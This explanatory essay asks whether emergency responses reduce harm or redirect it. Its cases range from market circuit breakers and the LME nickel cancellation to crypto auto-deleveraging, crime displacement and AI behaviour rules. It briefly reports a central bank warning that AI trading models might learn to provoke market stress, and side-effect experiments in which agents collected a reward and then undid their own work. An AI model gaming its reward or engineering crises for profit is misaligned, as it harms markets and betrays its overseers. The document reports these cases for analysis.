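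Bad news was already driving Chinese shares down, so the breaker did not cause the whole fall. If prices have to fall 10% because companies are worth less, a halt at 5% can change who bears the loss but cannot prevent it. People who sold before the halt passed part of their loss to the buyers, while those who had not sold in time bore all of theirs. In May 2010, by contrast, most prices recovered within 20 minutes, which suggests that the main problem was a shortage of buyers. An exchange has to decide whether to halt trading before it knows whether prices are falling because companies are worth less or because there are too few buyers.

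On 24 August 2015, the American price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and normally trades close to their value, because traders buy the fund and sell the shares when the fund is cheaper. This is hard when trading in the fund or many of its shares is paused. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held, and small investors with stop-loss orders sold at the reduced prices. The pauses may have protected buyers and sellers of individual shares while making it harder to price the funds that held them.

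The evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a halt on four days that month, but it never reached the 13% threshold after trading resumed. A working group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made the market-wide rules permanent. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, asked whether so many pauses had been necessary during what was clearly a major economic shock. Four halts are too few to settle the argument, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

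Together, these cases support short pauses when buyers suddenly become scarce, with thresholds that ordinary bad news seldom reaches. They give much less support to long halts triggered by price moves close to a normal day's range.

### Selling in other markets

Halting one market can send sellers to another. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders can leave the main market for a smaller one, where their sales might move prices more. In May 2010, selling pressure moved between markets even before the pause in E-Mini futures trading. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences, bought the cheap futures and sold an S&P 500 fund or the underlying shares. This spread the fall in prices to shareholders who didn't trade futures, but it also helped the futures market absorb the sales.

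Coordinated halts close some of these routes. When the market-wide breaker trips, trading stops in NYSE's options markets as well as in shares and stock-index futures. But an investor who must raise a fixed amount of cash may still be able to sell foreign shares, currency or cryptocurrency instead, in which case the halt has moved the sale to another market. A study of one exchange would miss this harm, just as a company's attack logs don't record attacks on its neighbours.

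Halting all trading would prevent the displacement but leave more people unable to trade when they need to. Some need to sell to pay wages or repay a loan, and others need to buy because a rising price is ruining them. A halt of a few seconds hardly affects either group, but one that lasts for days can bankrupt a solvent business.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might respond to a shock in the same way and so amplify it. It added that a model could learn that market stress creates chances to profit, and then act to make stress more likely. A trading agent could also learn from past prices to sell just before a trading halt, even if nobody programmed it to. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund had recommended that regulators adapt circuit breakers to crashes that AI trading might start. Exchanges could test new thresholds with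 simulated agents trained with the circuit breaker in place, because agents trained without it would have no reason to rush to trade before a halt.

### Nickel trading in London

In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) paused nickel trading and cancelled trades already made. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fears about the supply of nickel, and the Chinese producer Tsingshan had bet heavily on a lower price. As the price rose, traders with such bets had to buy nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher still. It went from about $48,000 a tonne at the close on 7 March to more than $100,000 early the next morning.

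The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 am and did not reopen the market until 16 March. Like the pause of May 2010, the suspension stopped the spiral and applied to buyers and sellers alike, but it lasted eight days instead of five seconds. During that time, manufacturers could not adjust their nickel contracts on the exchange.

At midday on 8 March, the LME announced that it would also cancel every nickel trade since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Someone who had bought a tonne for $48,000 and sold it that morning for $80,000 lost a profit of $32,000. The buyer, perhaps a trader closing a losing position, no longer had to pay the $80,000. Unlike the suspension, the cancellation took completed gains from particular people and relieved others of the matching losses.

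Whether this was redirection depends on what would have happened otherwise. The LME argued that the morning's prices would have required its members to put up nearly $20 billion in extra collateral, and that several would have defaulted. If those defaults had brought down the clearing house, which guarantees trades, the winning sellers might not have been paid in full. They would then have been affected parties, at least for the unpaid part. If the clearing house would have survived, the LME moved losses onto people who were safe. It could also have moved smaller losses by cancelling only the latest and most extreme trades.

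The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued the LME for about $456 million and $15 million respectively. The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The LME's rules allowed it to cancel trades when it thought this appropriate, and the courts found that it had acted rationally and had no duty to first consult the traders who would lose money. They did not decide that cancelling every trade was the best response. In 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million over its controls during the episode. Unlike the dock owner in *Vincent*, the sellers got no compensation from the LME.

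### Closing winners' positions

Cryptocurrency exchanges have automated a similar decision. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a futures contract with no expiry date, which traders can buy with a small deposit as collateral.

Suppose a trader bets that an asset priced at $100 will rise, and puts up a $10 deposit. At $90 the deposit is gone, so the exchange tries to close the bet before then. If the price drops straight to $80, the trader has lost $20 but put up only $10. The short seller on the other side, who bet on a fall, is owed $20. An insurance fund normally supplies the missing $10. If the fund is empty, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the short seller's bet at $90 and leaves a profit of $10 instead of $20.

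The exchange has to choose whose bets to close. BitMEX ranks profitable traders by this score:

Score = percentage profit × effective leverage

Effective leverage is the size of the bet divided by the money the trader can still lose before going bankrupt. Suppose two traders each bet $100 on a fall, and the price drops to $80. Both have made 20% on the bet, but their effective leverage differs because one put up $20 of collateral and the other $100.

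| Trader | Size of bet now | Money left | Leverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 of collateral | $80 | $40 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| $100 of collateral | $80 | $120 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The exchange closes the first trader's bet before the second's. BitMEX shows traders roughly where they stand in the queue, so they can lower their rank by adding collateral. According to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that use this kind of ranking. The usual justification is that highly leveraged winners endanger the exchange. But Chitra reports complaints from profitable traders with little leverage who lost their positions.

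The closed position may also have been a hedge. A trader who owns 100 coins may bet that their price will fall, so that gains on the bet cover losses on the coins. If the exchange closes the bet at $80 and the price then drops to $60, the trader loses $2,000 that the bet would have covered. This harm is new, because the trader was protected from the falling price until the exchange closed the bet.

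Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging*, a user with no open positions never shares in the platform's losses. This protects unaffected parties more strictly than the LME's power to cancel trades, but the exchange still chooses which profitable traders bear the losses.

### The crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a sudden fall in cryptocurrency prices exhausted insurance funds at several exchanges. Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Its public records, which Chitra analysed, list 34,983 forced closures affecting 19,337 accounts.

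Chitra estimates that the losing traders were about $100 million short. The closures cost winning traders between $45 million and $51.7 million more than was needed to cover the shortfall. If the winners had to cover all of it, the transfer ratio was about 1.5, and roughly a third of their losses were avoidable. The rest were unavoidable once the insurance money had gone, because somebody had to bear the shortfall.

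These figures are uncertain. They come from a reconstruction from public data, and Chitra revised the method after critics objected that auto-deleveraging takes traders' profits but returns their collateral. The size of the loss also depends on when one measures it. A short seller whose bet closed near the bottom may have been better off than one who held on while prices recovered.

*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that two exchanges can cover the same shortfall but differ greatly in how fair the result is. In Chitra's example, three winning traders have profits of 8, 4 and 0.5. The exchange needs 7.5 from them and ranks the second trader highest.

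| Profit before | Loss under the queue | Loss at an equal percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The queue takes everything from the second trader and nothing from the third, while the proportional rule takes 60% from each. Chitra argues that only the proportional rule satisfies several reasonable fairness conditions, such as that traders cannot reduce their losses by splitting their holdings among several accounts.

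But equal percentage cuts can leave the exchange in more danger. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) instead chooses cuts to minimise future losses. Suppose two traders have $100 each, one with a bet of $200 and the other with a bet of $600, and the exchange has to halve the total from $800 to $400. Proportional cuts leave bets of $100 and $300. If the price then moves 40% against them, the second trader loses $120, which is $20 more than they have. The water-filling rule cuts only the most leveraged positions until they reach a common level. The second trader bears the entire cut, and both traders end up with bets of $200. The same price movement then costs each of them $80, which both can pay, so the exchange avoids another round of losses.

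*Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) describes a family of rules that runs from proportional cuts to water-filling, with one parameter controlling the balance between equal treatment and lower risk. It suggests that an exchange use past data to set a risk limit, then choose the fairest rule within it. In a replay of the October crash in 18 markets, a range of intermediate rules would have spread the cuts more evenly than Hyperliquid did and left less risk behind. The replay holds traders' positions fixed, but real traders would probably change their bets if they knew the rule had changed.

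Their rules also don't depend on the price at which a trader opened a position. BitMEX and Hyperliquid use that price, so a trader there could close a position and immediately reopen it to look less profitable. The trader's risk would be the same, but someone else would move up the queue.

Chitra proves that when leverage is high enough for losses to exceed the insurance fund, no fixed rule for reallocating them can keep an exchange solvent, treat winning traders fairly and preserve the exchange's revenue all at once. Lower limits on borrowing would mitigate the harm by reducing the shortfall itself, but exchanges earn fees from highly leveraged trading.

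### Traders who accepted the rules

An exchange can answer most of these complaints by pointing out that traders agreed to its rulebook. They chose a risky market in the hope of profit, whereas the pedestrian did not agree to anything. The German judges rejected a similar argument when they called it a fiction that airline passengers consent to being shot down. But that case concerned lives rather than profits, and a trader can look up the rule before trading.

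Still, agreeing to a rulebook is different from agreeing to a particular loss. Hypercall, another trading platform, warns users that auto-deleveraging can close a position "without your consent, at a price you did not choose". Agreement also means more when people can work out what they are accepting. A trader on BitMEX can calculate a score and watch it change. Nickel traders knew that the LME could cancel trades when it saw fit, but they could not have worked out their chance of losing a morning's profits.

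Whether someone is an unaffected party depends on the baseline, not on their consent. In the first example, the exchange had only $10 for a short seller who was owed $20. If nobody else was going to supply the rest, the short seller was already an affected party and would have lost $10 anyway. When an exchange takes more than it needs, or puts a loss that many would have shared onto a few, it makes the people who bear the loss worse off than they would have been. That transfer is not mitigation, though their consent may justify it.

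The agreement also binds only the people who made it. A pension fund may accept an exchange's rules on behalf of savers who have never heard of the exchange, and a factory may lose an order because its customer's nickel contract is frozen. Neither the savers nor the factory's workers had a chance to read the rules or reduce their exposure.

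## Measuring whether harm fell or moved

In the first example, pedestrians A, B and C faced expected harms of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 if the car kept going, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 if it braked, and 0, 0 and 0.4 if it swerved. The transfer ratio compares each person with the baseline separately:

Relief = the sum of all reductions in harm

Imposed harm = the sum of all increases in harm

Transfer ratio = imposed harm / relief

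| Response | Relief | Imposed harm | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake and steer slightly | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Swerve | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

A transfer ratio of zero means that the response made nobody worse off. At 1, the response moved harm without reducing the total, and above 1 it increased the total. The ratio was devised for this reference and is not an established measure. It means little without the amount of relief, since a car that barely braked would also score zero. If a response helps nobody, the ratio is undefined because there is no relief to divide by.

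The ratio does not distinguish moving a threat from creating new harm. Suppose the car could spare A and B by braking, but so hard that the driver behind faced a 0.4 chance of dying. Relief would be 1.2 and imposed harm 0.4, the same as for the swerve, even though the harm to that driver is new.

The ratio also does not show whether the people who lost were unaffected to begin with, so it cannot distinguish redirection from aggravation. Distinguishing them requires a threshold for "little" harm. An analyst should choose this threshold beforehand and check whether a different one would change the label.

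### Harm inside an average

Expected harm is an average, so it can fall even when an action harms particular people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who have it. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Each patient's risk of death falls from 0.5 to 0.2 under either treatment, so the transfer ratio is zero for both. But doctors prefer the first, because the second kills some patients who would have recovered on their own.

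Richens and colleagues capture the difference by asking what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the agent's action, ā is the default action, x is the circumstances and y is the actual outcome. U is the value of an outcome to the person. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, with each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

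If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a patient who dies after the second treatment had an even chance of surviving without it, so h is 0.5. One patient in five dies after this treatment, so the expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.4, since half of the 80% who recover would otherwise have died. The first treatment has zero harm and a benefit of 0.3. Dividing harm by benefit gives 0.25 for the second treatment and zero for the first, so a transfer ratio based on outcomes can distinguish the two treatments, which a ratio based on averages could not do.

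Benefit minus harm comes to 0.3 in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the change in expected utility. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any increase in harm that brings an equal increase in benefit. They propose subtracting a penalty:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the system's harm aversion. The definition of harm covers one person, but the calculation extends to the three pedestrians if their harms can be summed and braking never kills anyone who would have survived had the car kept going. Braking then scores −0.6 and swerving scores −0.4 − 0.4λ. The car brakes whenever λ is above 0.5, which means weighting harm more than 1.5 times as heavily as benefit.

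These measurements require a causal model, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If a trial finds 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it, the treatment could have harmed anywhere from zero to 20% of patients. For a car, the model has to predict what each pedestrian would have suffered if the car had kept going, and an error in that prediction changes the estimates of both harm and benefit.

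### Following the harm along its path

Richens and colleagues also give a path-specific version, which can help separate redirection from new harm and displacement. The formula is the same, but the analyst computes y* by replacing the action with the default, letting that change spread only along chosen causal paths, and holding everything else at its actual value.

In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm of Alice's theft is zero, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. The direct harm is the whole loss, because Bob would still have his clubs if Alice had not stolen them and Eve, as actually happened, had stolen nothing.

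The hijacked airliner case has the same structure. Shooting the plane down does its doomed passengers almost no total harm, but the direct harm is their deaths. The German court's view was much closer to counting direct harm.

Suppose a network provider reroutes traffic during an attack. This restores 20 units of service to the target and costs other companies 6, for a transfer ratio of 0.3. An analyst could divide the 6 units by path:

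| Path from the provider's action | Harm | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Attack traffic arrives on another company's link | 3 | Redirection |
| Attackers give up and choose another company | 2 | Displacement |
| The routing change itself breaks a connection | 1 | New harm |

Only half of the imposed harm is redirection. The parts will not always add up to the total, because paths can interact. For example, a displaced attack may knock a company offline only because rerouted traffic had already filled its link. In that case, neither path alone would have caused the outage.

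In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. This is a serious problem if the modeller works for the company whose system did the damage. Listing the paths before calculating anything would limit that freedom, though somebody would still have to decide which paths to list.

### The car that hits a fence

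Beckers and colleagues illustrate their own definition with a car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. An alert would give the car's driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react, but the car would crash in eight. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary vehicle and injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says that the car harmed him, and that with a warning he could have steered around the vehicle.

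Suppose the outcome for Bob is worth 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other vehicle. Under the formula from Richens and colleagues, the harm is zero if the default action is to carry on. If the default is to alert Bob, and he is right about his driving, the harm is 0.5.

Beckers and colleagues instead compare the outcome with a default utility, which is a level of well-being. By their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than an alternative. When they work out what the action caused, they may hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that the car never hit the stationary vehicle. With that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not crashed into the fence. So if the default is being unhurt, the car harmed him.

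An added category, "strict harm", excludes cases where the alternative would really have turned out worse. Hitting the fence did Bob no strict harm if the car's only other option was to carry on, but it did if the car could also have alerted him and he would have escaped. The manufacturer and Bob can agree about everything that happened in the crash and still disagree about the harm, because they use different defaults or different lists of options.

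*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm by how far an outcome falls short of the default or the best alternative, whichever is lower. The paper rejects doing nothing as the default for medical treatment, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. With being cured as the default, it finds that the first of the two treatments harms 16% of patients and the second 20%, compared with zero and 10% on the other method. The 16% are patients who die after the first treatment but would have been cured by the second.

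Their objection seems right about hospitals, which have a duty to treat. But using "unhurt" as the default works less well for separating redirection from mitigation, because it counts braking as a harm to A and B. C complains that the car put a safe person in danger, and only a comparison with what would otherwise have happened can show that.

A default action is also easier to manipulate. As Beckers and colleagues point out in their earlier paper, an agent that performs the default action does no harm by definition. A carmaker that used its own planner as the default would therefore get a perfect score, even if its cars often drove onto the pavement. Someone other than the manufacturer should set the default, and reporting results under two or three defaults would show how much they depend on that choice.

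### Three baselines for the same swerve

Researchers who train AI agents to avoid side effects have to choose a baseline too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract points from an agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline. They compare three:

- the starting state, which is how things were when the agent began;
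- inaction, which is how things would be if the agent had done nothing throughout;
- stepwise inaction, which is how things would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

In one of the small simulated grids used for testing, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would change the world permanently. Neither inaction baseline produced this interference.

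In another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt before it falls off and breaks. Under many of the penalties that used the inaction baseline, the agent learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so keeping it intact counted as a departure from the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided this because the agent was penalized only once for each change. A penalty on imposed harm alone would also remove the incentive to put the vase back, since rescuing it imposes harm on nobody.

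None of these penalties records who gains or loses, but the baselines can be applied to the three pedestrians.

| Baseline | Comparison | Harm to A, B and C in the baseline | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The street before the emergency | 0, 0, 0 | Adds 0.6 | Adds 0.4 |
| Inaction | A car that never set off | 0, 0, 0 | Adds 0.6 | Adds 0.4 |
| Stepwise inaction, as the swerve begins | A car that keeps going | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | Removes 0.6 | Removes 1.2, adds 0.4 |
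| Stepwise inaction, halfway through the swerve | A car already heading for C | 0, 0, 0.4 | Removes part of C's risk | Adds nothing |

With either of the first two baselines, both responses look purely harmful, and the swerve looks better because it causes less total harm. The result is different with the inaction baseline if inaction is measured from the moment A and B come into view, because doing nothing then means hitting them.

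Stepwise inaction gives the expected label at the start of the swerve, but halfway through, the swerve appears to impose no risk on C. A planner that resets its baseline at every time step had the same problem. The remedy is to add up the risk added over the whole manoeuvre instead of judging only the latest step. If the car drifts towards C in ten small movements, each adds a little to C's risk, and together they add 0.4.

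The comparison must also cover a long enough period, because a slight turn of the steering wheel hurts nobody in the next tenth of a second but can cause a crash later. To account for delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues run both versions of the world forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and compare the two futures.

Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define for a car. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash at any moment if it stops steering. If not steering is the baseline, an agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. The car in the pedestrian example has just come round a bend. If doing nothing meant letting go of the wheel, the car might run onto the pavement anyway, and C would become an affected party. Following the road at the current speed is a better baseline, but it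 works only for vehicles, so every other kind of system needs its own.

### Adding up harm across people

With a baseline in place, an analyst can add up the harms, but the total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only poor African Americans. Most of us would judge these policies very differently, though the totals are equal. The same is true of a policy that is certain to harm one named person and a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

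They propose adding a penalty α whenever the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. For the three pedestrians, suppose that each person counts as a group, the default is being unhurt, α is 1 and β is 0.2. Braking causes an average harm of 0.2, and nobody's harm is more than 0.1 above that, so there is no penalty and the score is 0.6. Swerving causes an average harm of 0.13, but C's harm is 0.27 above that, so the penalty raises the score from 0.4 to 1.4. Braking therefore has the lower score and is preferred.

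With β at 0.3, the penalty disappears and swerving ranks first. Someone also has to list the groups in advance, so an injustice to a group nobody thought of, such as people who live beside a particular junction, would go unnoticed. If every available policy harms some listed group disproportionately, the penalties cancel out and only the totals matter. A simpler safeguard is to report, alongside the transfer ratio, the largest increase in any one person's harm.

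Beckers and colleagues also let analysts weight probabilities, because people often treat a very small risk as zero. They use this weighting to explain why most people want a driverless car to travel at the speed limit even after learning that a slower car would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. Weighting may describe people's reactions well, but it would measure redirection badly, because rounding tiny risks down to zero would miss the harm from small shifts that planners repeat many times.

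### When crime moves next door

Criminologists have measured displacement in the field for decades without a causal model of each offender. Police might protect one neighbourhood and then count crimes there, in a surrounding buffer area and in a control area that the measure could not have affected. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined these counts in the weighted displacement quotient:

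WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) / (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀)

R is the number of crimes in the protected area, D the number in the buffer and C the number in the control area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Dividing by C adjusts for crime rising or falling everywhere.

Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 70 in the protected area and rise from 100 to 110 next door, while the control area stays at 1,000. Then

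WDQ = (0.110 − 0.100) / (0.070 − 0.100) = −1/3

A negative value suggests displacement. Between zero and −1, the displacement is smaller than the protected area's gain, and below −1 it is larger. A positive value means that crime also fell next door, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. When the control area is stable, the transfer ratio for displacement is the same number without the minus sign, so this result matches the swerve's ratio of one third.

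The answer depends heavily on the control area. If thefts there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, each neighbourhood could have expected 90 thefts. The same counts would then put the protected area 20 below expectation and its neighbour 20 above, giving a quotient of −1 and suggesting that the police had prevented no thefts overall.

If thefts happen independently, a count that averages 100 will commonly vary by about 10 in either direction, so the rise from 100 to 110 could easily be due to chance. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, recommends the quotient for its simplicity but warns that its results are only descriptive. Bowers and Johnson themselves listed attribution as a difficulty, since crime in a neighbouring area may change for reasons unrelated to the scheme.

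The COPS Office's guide for American police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, uses a real project in Lancashire, England, as an example. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide gives the quotient as 0.411, but these counts produce about 0.26. Either figure suggests that the buffer area also benefited. Compared with the trend in the control area, the project prevented about 131 crimes across the target and buffer areas.

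### How often crime moves

Crime prevention can reduce crime overall even when some of it moves elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. According to the COPS Office, they found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators had looked for it, and diffusion, where the benefits spread beyond a project's target, in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than the project had prevented.

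These percentages show how often evaluators saw signs of movement, not how much crime moved, and many of the studies had weak designs. Still, other research has found similar results. In a British neighbourhood programme, 23% of the 383 buffer zones showed diffusion and only 2% showed displacement. A systematic review of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was uncommon.

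One explanation is that finding a new target takes effort and carries risk for an offender. A casual shoplifter who meets better security at the local shop is unlikely to travel across town to steal the same item. People who need money for drugs, or who steal for a living, have more reason to look elsewhere. An automated defence against professional extortionists may therefore displace more harm than these averages suggest.

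A count of crimes can also miss a change in severity. The COPS Office calls displacement "benign" when it does less harm than the original crime, for example when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" when it does more. If a project prevents 30 burglaries and causes 10 armed robberies, the quotient could still look favourable. An analyst would have to weight each crime by its harm, just as someone comparing a wrongful removal with a hateful post has to judge how harmful one is relative to the other.

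### Car trackers that thieves could and could not see

Two studies of Lojack show how much displacement can depend on what attackers know. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car to help police find the car after a theft. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and more modestly in the rest of the state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that the theft rate dropped by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and nearly 20% in Los Angeles after the device arrived.

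Other causes may have contributed to those falls. But any car might have carried a transmitter, so thieves had reason to avoid every car, and owners without transmitters also benefited. Ayres and Levitt contrast this with visible precautions such as barbed wire, which may send criminals to the unprotected house next door.

In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts to track each model in each state. The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year. The transfer ratio is 22/119, or 0.18.

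He found no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models. This makes sense if they were stealing to order for the spare-parts trade, since parts from another model would not fit. Car owners in the other states suffered the extra thefts but had no say in Ford's agreement with Lojack.

The comparison between the two countries suggests that attackers are less likely to move to other targets when they cannot detect a defence in advance. It is not a controlled experiment, since the countries' car thieves and police differ in many ways. A company that advertises its protection against network attacks may be safer as a result, but attackers then know to try somebody else.

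### Harm outside the study

The extra Mexican thefts happened in other states. A researcher who looked only at the area around Mexico City would have missed most of them and concluded that harm had fallen. Cahill's study of crime around rebuilt public housing used two rings, 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site, because displacement usually weakens with distance. That approach makes sense for burglars who know their own streets, but less sense for stolen car parts and none for an online attacker, whose nearest alternative target may be a similar company on another continent.

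A bigger buffer does not solve the problem, because the same number of displaced crimes is harder to detect in a larger total. Ten extra thefts may be noticeable in an area that normally has 100, but they are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in an area that normally has 10,000. It is better to predict where offenders would go and measure there, as Gonzalez-Navarro did by following the same car models. Some studies of banned online communities similarly track the same users across several sites.

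The COPS Office guide warns that offenders may move to places that share no records, or to crimes that victims seldom report. A study may then find no displacement only because the displaced crimes were not counted.

Harm that moves into the control area distorts the result in another way. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 70 in a protected state, and 10 of the missing thefts move to the comparison state, where thefts rise from 100 to 110. Subtracting one change from the other makes the measure appear to have cut thefts in the protected state by 40 instead of 30, so researchers count displaced harm as extra success. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this by comparing each group of cars with its own past and allowing for local trends. But researchers using this method can mistake the effect of anything else that changed at the same time for an effect of Lojack.

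Displacement can also take time, because offenders have to find new targets and perhaps learn new methods. Yet the COPS Office notes that most evaluations follow a project for less than two years. Suppose a project prevents 30 thefts a year from the start, while thefts next door rise by 2 in the first year, 10 in the second and 24 in the third. The cumulative transfer ratio is 0.07 after one year, 0.2 after two and 0.4 after three. Benefits can be slow to appear as well. At the public housing sites that Cahill studied in Milwaukee, the reduction in crime grew over time, so an early measurement would have understated the redevelopment's effect.

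## Testing AI systems for the difference

The transfer ratio describes what a response has already done, but anyone about to put an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) in charge of a network or a set of flood gates needs to know beforehand whether it will move harm onto people who were safe. A natural place to look for a rule is the long documents that developers publish on how their models should behave.

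### What developers' written rules cover

Suppose an agent controls the flood gates of a river district, and water is about to flood 100 homes. It can open the west gate, which diverts most of the water into an empty basin, so only 20 of those homes flood. Or it can open the east gate, which keeps all 100 dry but sends water into the next district, where it floods 20 homes that were safe. Either choice floods 20 homes, but opening the west gate mitigates the harm, while opening the east gate redirects it.

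Anthropic published its guidance for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, list eight things that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm:

- how likely the harm is;
- what difference Claude's action makes;
- how severe and how reversible the harm is;
- how many people it affects;
- whether Claude is its proximate cause;
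- whether anyone consented;
- how far Claude is responsible, for example if someone deceived it;
- how vulnerable the people involved are.

Severity and numbers are the same for both gates. Consent counts against the east gate, and so does proximate cause, because the agent itself would send the water into the next district. The item about what difference Claude makes could also separate the gates if Claude applied it to each person. The 20 homes that still flood after the west gate opens would have flooded anyway, while the 20 beyond the east gate would have stayed dry. Applied to the total, the item shows no difference, because opening either gate leaves 80 fewer homes under water. Askell and colleagues' example, a request for freely available information, does not settle how to apply the item here.

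The list therefore contains most of what an agent would need to prefer the west gate, but it does not distinguish moving a harm from reducing or creating one. If the agent could save the 100 homes only by cutting off the power to 20 safe ones, it would again be the proximate cause of a harm that nobody had consented to.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues distinguish redirection from displacement, though not in those words. They treat harm that Claude does directly as generally worse than harm that a third party freely does with Claude's help. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. They also compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. The contractor comparison helps when a client wants protection that would harm a stranger, but it helps less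 when everyone who might be harmed is a stranger, like the pedestrians in the road and the one on the pavement.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. In its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganises the Spec around five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. The flooding of either set of 20 homes is foreseeable, so this wording does not rank the two outcomes.

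The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier gives more specific guidance on side effects. Under this guidance, a model should fit its actions closely to the objective, prefer reversible steps, and disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. This favours the west gate, since people in the next district are non-users. But the examples of side effects range from buying tickets to deleting files, so the guidance covers harm from any source and has no separate category for moving a danger. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these points as considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively.

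Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision moved side-effect control from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can set it aside with an explicit instruction. He regrets the change but also passes on the view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. That may be right about side effects that fall on the user. The district that employs the flood agent can accept a bill or a lost file, but it has no right to accept a flood on its neighbours' behalf. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that firm limits remain where people need protection, so the agent would presumably still refuse an order to flood a village. It is less certain that those limits cover smaller losses to outsiders.

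The two companies also treat inaction differently. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should never see an unhelpful response as automatically safe. OpenAI's 2025 version told models to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. A model that applied that rule to the east gate would leave it shut, and an observer could easily mistake this for a considered objection to diverting floods.

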